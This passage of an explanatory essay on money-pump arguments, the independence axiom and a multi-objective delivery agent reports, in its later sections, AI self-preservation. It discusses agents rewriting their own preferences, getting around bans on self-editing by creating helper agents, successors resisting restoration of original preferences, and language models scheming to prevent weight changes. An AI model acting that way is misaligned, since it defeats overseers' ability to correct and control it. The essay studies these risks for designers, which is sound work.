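- Only what can still happen affects which choice is rational. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability.
- If the agent prefers one thing to another, it is willing to pay at least some small amount to get it.
- A rational agent that knows which offers are coming does not pay for something it could keep for free by walking away.
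- The situation is possible, and preferences that force an irrational choice in one possible situation are irrational in every situation.

Reasoning backwards from later choices is controversial when it requires assuming that someone will act rationally after already acting irrationally. Gustafsson's pump avoids this problem because the agent's predicted choice is to pay the trader, which ends the trading at once. The pump also works without any assumption about how the agent ranks unusual lotteries, as long as the agent strictly prefers C to A and strictly prefers the mixture containing A to the one containing C.

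Critics object that money-pump arguments would also count against agents that maximise expected utility, since an endless series of offers can trap them too. Suppose each trade adds a little food, but an agent that never stops trading must return all of it and incur a penalty. An ESR agent seems to have a reason to accept every trade. Gustafsson replies that it cannot be rationally required to accept them all, because an agent that expected to accept every later trade would see that refusing the first was better.

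### Paying not to know

The sophisticated agent's wish to remain ignorant is a disadvantage even when there is no trader. If it has to choose between A and C for heads, deciding before it sees the coin is worth 2 and deciding afterwards is worth only 0.5, so it would give up as much as 1.5 per household to avoid looking.

*Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (Wakker, 1988) shows that every violation of independence leads the agent to turn down free information in some choice. Suppose someone prefers X to Y but prefers a mixture of Y and Z to a mixture of X and Z with the same probabilities. If she learns whether the chance event has led to Z before she chooses, she will choose X whenever it hasn't, so she ends up with the mixture of X and Z. If she chooses without learning this, she can take the mixture of Y and Z, which she prefers, so she turns down the information even though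 it is free. Someone who maximises expected utility never has a reason to do this, because she can always ignore what she learns.

This argument requires only that she predicts the choice she will make after looking and has no way to prevent it, whether or not she approves of that choice in advance.

A sophisticated SER agent can have a reason to switch off a sensor or skip a check, even if both are free and accurate. The way the agent will act on the information can make the outcome worse by the agent's own measure, whereas a designer would normally expect better information to improve its decisions.

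Wakker's result does not mean that such an agent avoids all information. Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, objects that the argument requires a single chance event to settle both mixtures. If B is replaced with (5,7), for example, the agent chooses between an even chance of A or (5,7) and an even chance of C or (5,7). Without information it chooses the gamble with A, which is worth 3.5. If one coin settles both gambles and the agent looks first, it takes C over A on heads, and its choice is worth only 3. But if each gamble has its own coin and the agent sees both, it gets (5,7) three times out of four and C otherwise. This averages (4, 5.5), which is worth 4, so the agent prefers to look.

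Another commentator, the economist David Kelsey, asks whether it is always irrational to decline information. Even if the result would not change their options, someone might refuse a test for a gene that causes early death because they do not want to live with the knowledge. Wakker replies that if the knowledge affects neither the person's actions nor their well-being, they should be indifferent to the test. If it causes dread, the dread belongs in the description of the outcome. In his original paper, he concedes that this kind of reply can make his defence look circular, because it attributes every exception to something the model left out.

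The delivery agent, at least, has no dread to avoid. Its aversion comes entirely from how it applies u.

Schlee's *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory* partly defends theories that drop independence by showing that perfect information never has negative value for an agent that satisfies a weak dominance axiom. This defense does not cover the SER agent. Learning the result of the coin toss gives it perfect information, since nothing else is uncertain, and that information has negative value. The agent also violates dominance, because before the toss it prefers the plan with A, although C is better after heads and the plans are the same after tails. Some alternatives to expected utility for a single quantity, such as money, avoid this violation, but an SER agent that likes to offset one household's loss with another's gain cannot.

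### Sticking to the plan

A resolute agent avoids both pumps. In the first, it buys the coin for 0.1 and keeps the result, ending with (3.9, −0.1) or (−0.1, 3.9). One household has less than under C, but the other has more, so the agent does not suffer a sure loss. In the second, it refuses both offers and pays nothing.

The idea of resolute choice comes from the philosopher Edward McClennen, who set it out at length in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). The forum post *On The Independence Axiom* argues that Hammond's derivation of independence does not rule out resolute choice, because keeping to a plan is enough to prevent a trader from exploiting the agent, even if the agent also considers branches that did not occur.

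The same post claims that sophisticated agents are also immune to money pumps, because they never make a plan that they will abandon. They are immune to the first pump but not to Gustafsson's, in which the agent plans to pay and follows its plan.

Gustafsson replies that resolute choice looks plausible only until someone explains how it works. He considers six explanations and rejects them all:

- The agent acts against its preferences. He considers this irrational, because those preferences already include everything it cares about.
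- The agent changes its preferences when it adopts a plan. If it has to do this to avoid losses, the original preferences still seem irrational.
- The agent becomes unable to depart from the plan. This adds an option that the original problem did not contain, and the option may have a cost.
- The agent has a second-order preference for being steadfast. Any such preference should already be part of its overall preferences.
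- The agent cares whether it kept to the plan. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about this for its own sake, once the reasons for the plan have gone.
- The agent follows the plan unless it prefers not to. This does not help here, because after heads it does prefer C.

The fifth explanation changes the outcomes, as Broome's proposal did, so whether it succeeds depends on the judgement about which differences are worth caring about.

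These objections have less force against a machine whose policy is fixed after training. Gustafsson doubts that a person loses the ability to break a plan just by adopting it, but a program that looks up its action in a table cannot do otherwise. It also doesn't have to pay to bind itself when the trader arrives, because its developers bound it earlier. The remaining objection concerns the agent's preferences rather than its behaviour. Gustafsson distinguishes defeating a money pump from defeating the argument based on it, and an agent that is safe only because it never consults its preferences again has defeated only the pump.

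One objection to money pumps, raised in the forum question *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, is that an agent could remember what it has given up. This is a fair complaint about the simplest pumps, which treat every choice as the agent's last, and Gustafsson criticises them for the same reason. In his own argument the agent can remember everything, but he denies that lost options give it a reason to choose differently now.

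An agent with memory could avoid a sure loss by refusing any trade that leaves every household with less than the agent could have kept for it. This rule blocks both pumps, because it forbids ending with (0.8, 0.8) after giving up (1, 1), and it forbids paying the trader to leave. But in the second pump the agent would still accept C after heads, because C gives the second household more than A does. The agent's behaviour would then be worth 0.5 by its own measure, whereas paying the trader, which the rule forbids, would have secured 1.9.

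The case for keeping the coin's result is much simpler if the same households share many deliveries and u applies to the average delivery. Over 100 deliveries, an agent that pays 0.1 each time for the coin and keeps the result can expect a utility of about 1.74. An agent that never trades gets 1, and an agent that treats each delivery as separate and swaps back every time gets 0.8.

### Whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation

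Some writers on AI safety expect advanced systems to maximise expected utility, because otherwise someone could exploit them. Adam Bales examines this argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* and concludes that it fails. Elliott Thornley disputes the argument's mathematical basis in a 2023 forum post, *There are no coherence theorems*. He argues that results such as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, though often cited as proof, do not show that any agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to choose a strategy when another available strategy is certain to do better. The theorems establish which preferences an expected utility can represent, and a conclusion about exploitation requires further assumptions.

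The delivery agent example supports him on this. Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents can share the same u and the same violation of independence, but the first pump exploits only the naive agent and the second only the sophisticated one. Green's theorems connect preferences to losses, but they assume that the agent accepts any swap it likes at the time, and Gustafsson's argument requires separability.

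Thornley mainly discusses agents that violate completeness, meaning that for some pairs of options they neither prefer one to the other nor are indifferent. He points out that such an agent can protect itself by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. An SER agent cannot always follow this rule, because after it has given up C for the coin, both keeping the result and swapping back are worse than C.

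The blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments* also provisionally disagrees with Gustafsson. It notes that his money pumps for several axioms presuppose complete preferences, which some proposed designs for AI systems that accept being shut down don't have. This objection doesn't help SER, which has complete preferences because it gives every lottery a number. Gustafsson also doesn't rely on completeness for the weakest version of independence, which the delivery agent violates.

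### What an exploiter would need

The first pump works only if the agent evaluates its options again after the coin lands, ignores the branch that didn't happen, and does not foresee that it will do this. The trader and the agent must also both learn the result while a swap is still possible, because the agent can't get C back once the households have eaten the parcels.

The trader must also be able to take something that the agent's utility depends on. An agent can easily hand over parcels or money, but not passenger comfort. Even without a trader, an agent can waste resources. The naive agent that keeps tossing for the sealed crate would do so even if each toss used up 0.1 parcels' worth of each household's supplies.

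The trader does not need to know u exactly, but a mistake can be expensive. In the first pump, the trader gives up a claim to four parcels and receives two, plus the fee. If the agent turns out to be resolute and keeps the result, the trader loses 1.8 parcels. If the agent swaps back, the trader gains only 0.4. With a fee of f per household for each trade, the scheme makes an expected profit only if the probability of a swap back exceeds

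(1 − f)/(1 + f).

This is about 82 per cent when f is 0.1, but only about 5 per cent when f is 0.9. The naive agent would still accept the higher fee. A small fee is therefore risky for the trader, while a large fee makes the scheme attractive even if few agents are naive.

Green and Gustafsson reason from preferences and do not test trained agents, but we can predict from the learning algorithms' rules how such agents would respond to Gustafsson's pump. Multi-objective Q-learning, which chooses C after heads, would assign the vector (0.5, 2.5) to refusing the trader's first offer and (1.9, 1.9) to paying, so it should learn to pay. An algorithm that adjusts the whole policy should learn to refuse both offers if it finds the best policy. An experimenter could check both predictions in an environment with two decisions and one coin toss.

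## Whether such an agent would revise its own preferences

A sophisticated SER agent takes a sure (1,1) instead of tossing the coin, although the toss would be worth 2 if the agent kept to its plan. It declines the toss only because it knows it would choose C after heads. If it can alter its own program before the toss, it can make itself choose A after heads and then toss the coin.

The agent has a motive to change its preferences only before the coin lands, when a change that leads to A would raise the value of its behaviour from 1 to 2. After heads, the same change would lower the value of what is still to come from 1 to 0, so an agent that hasn't made it by then won't. A naive agent never makes the change because it doesn't foresee its own reversal, and an agent that always evaluates the whole plan doesn't need to.

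In this task the agent could commit in advance to an action after heads. In a long episode with many chance events, it would have to commit to an action for every situation that might arise. A more compact method is to give its later self new preferences that lead to the same choices.

### Supporting weights

The best SER plan also maximises some weighted sum of the objectives if u is concave and the attainable average return vectors form a convex set, which contains every point on the line between any two of its members. An agent that can randomise meets the second condition, because choosing randomly between two policies at the start gives an average return on the line between theirs, and the probabilities determine which point.

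The derivation is short if u is smooth. Let **m** be the best attainable average and **x** any other. Since the set is convex, the agent can also attain averages slightly closer to **x** than **m** is. Moving in that direction cannot increase u, or **m** would not be the best. So

∇u(**m**)·(**x** − **m**) ≤ 0,

where ∇u(**m**) lists the slopes of u at **m**, one for each objective. With these slopes as the weights **w**, this becomes **w**·**x** ≤ **w**·**m**, so no attainable average has a higher weighted sum than **m**. These are the supporting weights. As long as the slopes are not all zero, they give the agent a usable weighted sum.

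The smaller component has a kink where the two households are equal, so it has no single list of slopes there. But because the utility is concave, the points with higher utility than **m** form a convex set. This set doesn't overlap the attainable set, and a line through **m** separates the two. (With more objectives, it is a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent.) The vector of supporting weights is perpendicular to this line.

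If the delivery agent can choose A, B or C directly, the attainable averages fill a triangle with corners at (4,0), (0,4) and (1,1). The best is (2,2), and (½, ½) are the only weights for which no other attainable average has a higher weighted sum. If the agent instead chooses between A and C after heads, the attainable averages lie on the line segment between (0.5, 2.5) and (2,2). With equal weights, (2,2) scores 2 and (0.5, 2.5) scores 1.5. The point (2,2) also scores higher with any other weights that give the first household more than a quarter of the total.

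After heads, an agent with equal weights scores A at 2 and C at 1, so it chooses A as planned. A weighted sum satisfies independence, so this agent will not reverse its plan. The SER agent can therefore hand over the rest of the episode to an ordinary expected-utility maximiser and get the full value of 2.

This successor cares only about the total number of parcels, and the original concern for the worse-off household affects it only through the weights chosen before the toss. An ESR agent with the original u would choose C after heads, so the successor is not such an agent.

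An agent that cannot randomise may have no successor that maximises a weighted sum of the objectives and still chooses the option the agent prefers. Suppose the agent's only options have expected returns of (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1.9, 1.9), and it prefers the last. With any weights that add up to 1, that option scores 1.9, while at least one of the others scores 2 or more.

### Ties that the weights do not settle

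When the agent can choose A, B or C directly, equal weights give the coin and A the same score, so a successor with these weights might always choose A, which has an SER value of 0. The same happens in the task described by Kim and colleagues, where the best SER policy mixes two one-sided actions equally. Maximising a weighted sum leads to one of these actions alone, which has a lower SER value than even the balanced action, which no weighted sum selects.

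Ties can also occur after the toss. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.6. The best plan is then to choose A two-thirds of the time after heads, which averages (1.8, 1.8). The supporting weights are now (¼, ¾), and A and C both score 1. A successor that always chooses A has an SER value of 1.6, and one that always chooses C has 0.6. Adjusting the weights does not help, because under any other weights the successor always makes the same choice.

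This happens whenever the best plan mixes several policies. The mixture's score is the average of the policies' scores, and no policy can score higher than the mixture, so they must all score the same. The SER agent must therefore pass on the probabilities as well as the weights.

Kim and colleagues' learning method uses similar weights internally. To optimise a concave function of average returns, it assigns each objective a multiplier and uses these multipliers to turn the reward vector into a weighted sum at every step. The method also penalises departures from the recorded data, which determines a specific mixture of actions where the weighted sum alone would leave them tied.

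### An offer the agent did not foresee

The supporting weights depend on which averages the agent thinks it can attain. Suppose it adopts equal weights, the coin lands heads, and a new option D = (3,3) turns up that would not have been available after tails. The successor takes D because it scores 3 and A scores 2. But the average across heads and tails is now (1.5, 3.5), so the SER value falls from 2 to 1.5.

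If the agent had expected this offer, it would have given the first household a weight of more than ¾, so that A scored more than 3. But a successor with such weights would also exchange the coin for a sure (4,0) before the toss if it could, leaving an SER value of 0. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, (4,0) scores 3.2 and the coin scores 2.

Committing to the whole policy avoids the loss from D but makes the agent inflexible. If (3,3) is available whichever way the coin lands, the original agent would want it both times. The table gives the SER value of the resulting behaviour, assuming that the agent has already taken the coin:

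| What chooses after the toss | No new offer | (3,3) after heads only | (3,3) after either result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original agent, counting only future reward | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| An agent with equal weights | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| A fixed policy | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| An agent that compares whole policies again | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The last agent does best in every column, but it has to know what would have been available if the coin had landed the other way.

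How much a surprise matters depends on how often it occurs. If (3,3) turns up after only one head in ten, accepting it lowers the value from 2 to 1.95. For a smooth u, the weights can lead to the right choice when offers are rare and the wrong one when they are frequent. If u is the product of the two averages, the supporting weights are again equal. A successor offered (1,4) after heads accepts, because this raises the total from four parcels to five. Accepting raises the product from 4 to 4.07 if the offer comes after one head in ten, but lowers it to 2 if the offer comes after every head. The weights are the slopes of u at the planned average, so they are reliable only while the actual average stays close to the planned one.

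### Whether refusing (3,3) is a defect

After heads, an agent that keeps to its plan turns down three parcels for each household and instead gives four to the first and none to the second. This serves the original aim if the same households share many deliveries and the offer is repeated after every heads, because the first household then averages two parcels per delivery instead of 1.5.

In a single delivery, the refusal is much harder to defend, because the first household gains one parcel while the second loses three. Someone who values fair chances could reply that the first household risked getting nothing on tails in return for four parcels on heads. But the product of the averages also takes chances into account, and accepting (3,3) raises it from 4 to 5.25. The fault therefore lies more in a utility function that gives no weight to the second household's gain than in keeping to a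 plan.

The offer of (1,4), by contrast, favors the second household, which already gets four parcels on tails. If the offer follows every head and the agent always accepts, the second household gets four parcels every time and the first gets one or none. An agent that keeps to its plan refuses, while the successor with equal weights accepts to gain one extra parcel. A designer who chose the product to balance the two households would want the agent to refuse.

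### Omohundro's prediction

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) predicts that self-improving AI systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions, protect those functions from change and act approximately like rational economic agents. He explains in a talk on the paper (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009, transcript) that competition pressures a system to fix only the weaknesses its competitors are currently exploiting. A system that can examine its own design can look for every possible weakness, and has an incentive to remove them all if this doesn't take too many resources. Omohundro takes the expected utility theorem to show that this process leads towards maximising expected utility.

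The delivery agent partly supports this prediction, since it has a reason to change even if no trader approaches it. But it can remove the weakness by keeping its policy fixed or by evaluating whole plans, and neither requires it to rank lotteries by expected utility. If it adopts a weighted sum, the right weights vary with the task, so it has no reason to make any one set permanent.

If the change were permanent, the successor could later make choices that the original agent considers worse. Suppose the next delivery offers a sure (3,0) or a sure (1,1). The original agent would choose (1,1), but a successor with equal weights prefers (3,0), by 1.5 to 1. If the successor cares about later deliveries, it has a reason to stop anyone from restoring the original preferences. Omohundro expects this behaviour from almost any system with a utility function, because the best way to maximise that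 function is to keep pursuing it. The SER agent would therefore need to make the handover end automatically, or give the successor preferences only about what happens during the episode.

Omohundro allows a few exceptions to this rule. A system might delete parts of its utility function to save storage, or adopt a taste for retaliation to deter an attacker. The SER agent's change resembles the second case, except that it is meant to prevent the agent's own behaviour rather than an attacker's. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds cases in which refusing to change would be worse for the system's present goals. For example, a very poor system might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a company's products.

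Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 5*, accept that systems could develop in the way Omohundro describes but doubt that he has shown it to be likely. They give four reasons:

- Calculating the expected utility of every action is too expensive, so a real system could gain only part of the benefit.
- An expected-utility maximiser sacrifices anything its utility function leaves out, so a system that doesn't fully understand its own values might lose some of them permanently.
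- A system that is exploitable in theory may lose very little in practice. People, for instance, buy unnecessary extended warranties but rarely fall for the same scheme over and over.
- Members of a group might all agree to forgo this kind of rationality for the sake of cohesion.

The delivery agent shows how an agent could lose its values. Its successor with equal weights would choose (8,0) over (3,3), because the weights no longer include any preference for equal shares. The argument from small losses is weaker here, because the sophisticated agent gets only half the value it could have had, even without a trader.

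### Choosing policies instead of actions

Writers on decision theory call an agent "updateless" if it compares whole policies at every step, because it still considers possibilities that its observations have ruled out. It behaves like a resolute chooser without having to commit to a plan beforehand.

Some of these writers see policy-level choice as a reason to give up independence. The usual defence of the axiom is that only one possible world is actual. Wei Dai (2009), in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, points out that this defence fails if an agent is uncertain which of two locations in the world it occupies, because events at both are real.

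In his example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and your copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A, button B gives vaccine B, and button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to receive an effective vaccine, so you should press C. You cannot judge "I receive vaccine A" by itself, because its value depends on what your copy receives.

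The example is consistent with expected utility if the outcome includes what happens to both people. Then, if exactly one vaccine works and each is equally likely to work, pressing A or B succeeds with probability ½ and pressing C succeeds for certain. Treating a whole series of deliveries as the outcome solved the same problem for SER. But in a single delivery, heads and tails do not both happen, so this argument does not yet apply to the delivery agent.

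In a reply to Wei Dai, Vladimir Nesov extends the idea to ordinary chance. Suppose a coin toss determines which of two agents will exist, and each can produce either one unit of what it values or three units of what the other values. Each goal gets an average of half a unit if the agents work for their own goals, and 1.5 units if they work for each other's. Nesov concludes that agents should choose whole strategies across all the possibilities and then carry out their own part. Wei Dai infers that agents might merge their preferences into a compromise that need not maximise expected utility, but asks what rule would determine the compromise, a question an SER designer answers by choosing u.

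In a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Agreeing in advance to pay is worth $4,950 on average, but once the coin has landed tails, paying just loses you $100. Another participant in the discussion of this puzzle objects that the game is over once the coin has landed.

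Counterfactual mugging also shows that whether to choose between whole policies is a separate question from whether to satisfy independence. Someone who maximises expected money would want to agree in advance to pay, and their ranking of policies satisfies independence. Comparing whole policies removes the argument for the axiom from reversed plans, but it gives no reason to violate the axiom. That reason has to come from elsewhere, such as Garrabrant's argument that a compromise should be fair.

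### Whether expected utility is the only stable kind of mind

An SER agent that compares whole policies by the same u is stable, meaning it has no reason of this kind to revise itself. An agent that maximises a weighted sum is also stable. Anna Salamon considers the wider possibility that several kinds of mind could be stable in *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*. A VNM-agent permanently maximises the expected value of a fixed utility function.

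Salamon tentatively offers an economy as an example of another kind. Someone who cares a great deal about a possible event may spend money preparing for it and so have less influence if it does not happen. Adding a chance of the event therefore changes what the economy pursues if the event does not happen, which violates independence. Yet economies become more capable over time. Salamon says she has no theory of how an economy would protect itself from invaders or thieves, but she also has none of how a VNM-agent would stop new goals from taking over parts of its mind.

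She also suggests that some minds may look like VNM-agents only locally, as a sphere looks flat up close. This is true of an SER agent with a smooth u. When a choice changes its average returns only slightly, it behaves almost exactly like an agent with the supporting weights, so an observer who saw only such choices could easily mistake it for an expected-utility maximiser.

Steven Byrnes replies that many wants should survive reflection, including a wish to follow norms or be helpful. An agent judges a proposed change by its present preferences, and a plan to stop caring about something usually looks bad by that standard. The sophisticated SER agent is an exception, because its present preferences favour replacing the ones it would otherwise have after heads. Byrnes also warns that, other things equal, agents that care only about the distant future will have more effect on it than agents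 with other concerns. Competition could therefore favour them even if other agents are equally stable.

Salamon doubts that such agents would always create successors like themselves. A mind that only wants to explore one branch of mathematics might create researchers who enjoy mathematics in general, because supervising them closely would take a lot of resources. The SER agent has a similar reason to create a successor that doesn't share its preferences, because a successor with the same u would re-plan after heads and choose C.

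### What a designer should expect

These predictions come from reasoning about idealised agents, not from experiments in which SER agents could rewrite themselves. Salamon mentions that large language models sometimes scheme to prevent changes to their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. She asks whether they do this because any sufficiently intelligent mind would, or because they are imitating human predictions about AI. Byrnes thinks training has given them preferences about how they will behave in future. Whichever explanation is right, the models are protecting preferences they already have, which is weak evidence about whether an agent that violates independence would change its preferences to satisfy the axiom.

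A small experiment could test this more directly. Before the toss, the agent could choose to let a second program, which maximises the total number of parcels, act after heads. An agent trained with multi-objective Q-learning should learn to use this program, because the agent would choose C if it kept control. An algorithm that adjusts the whole policy should have no preference, because it can learn to choose A itself. A version that sometimes offered (3,3) after heads, an option that did not appear in training, would show what the agent loses by handing over control.

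Outside such an experiment, a designer cannot rely on forbidding an agent to edit its own code. Omohundro argues that a capable system would try to get around the ban, perhaps by building another agent to act for it. The delivery agent could send a courier with orders to give all four parcels to the first household if the coin lands heads. Removing the agent's motive to edit itself is safer. A designer can do this by training the whole policy from the start and then freezing it, or by letting the agent re-plan only over whole policies. The motive is also absent if the outcome is a whole series of deliveries to the same households, because the agent then already maximises an ordinary expected utility.
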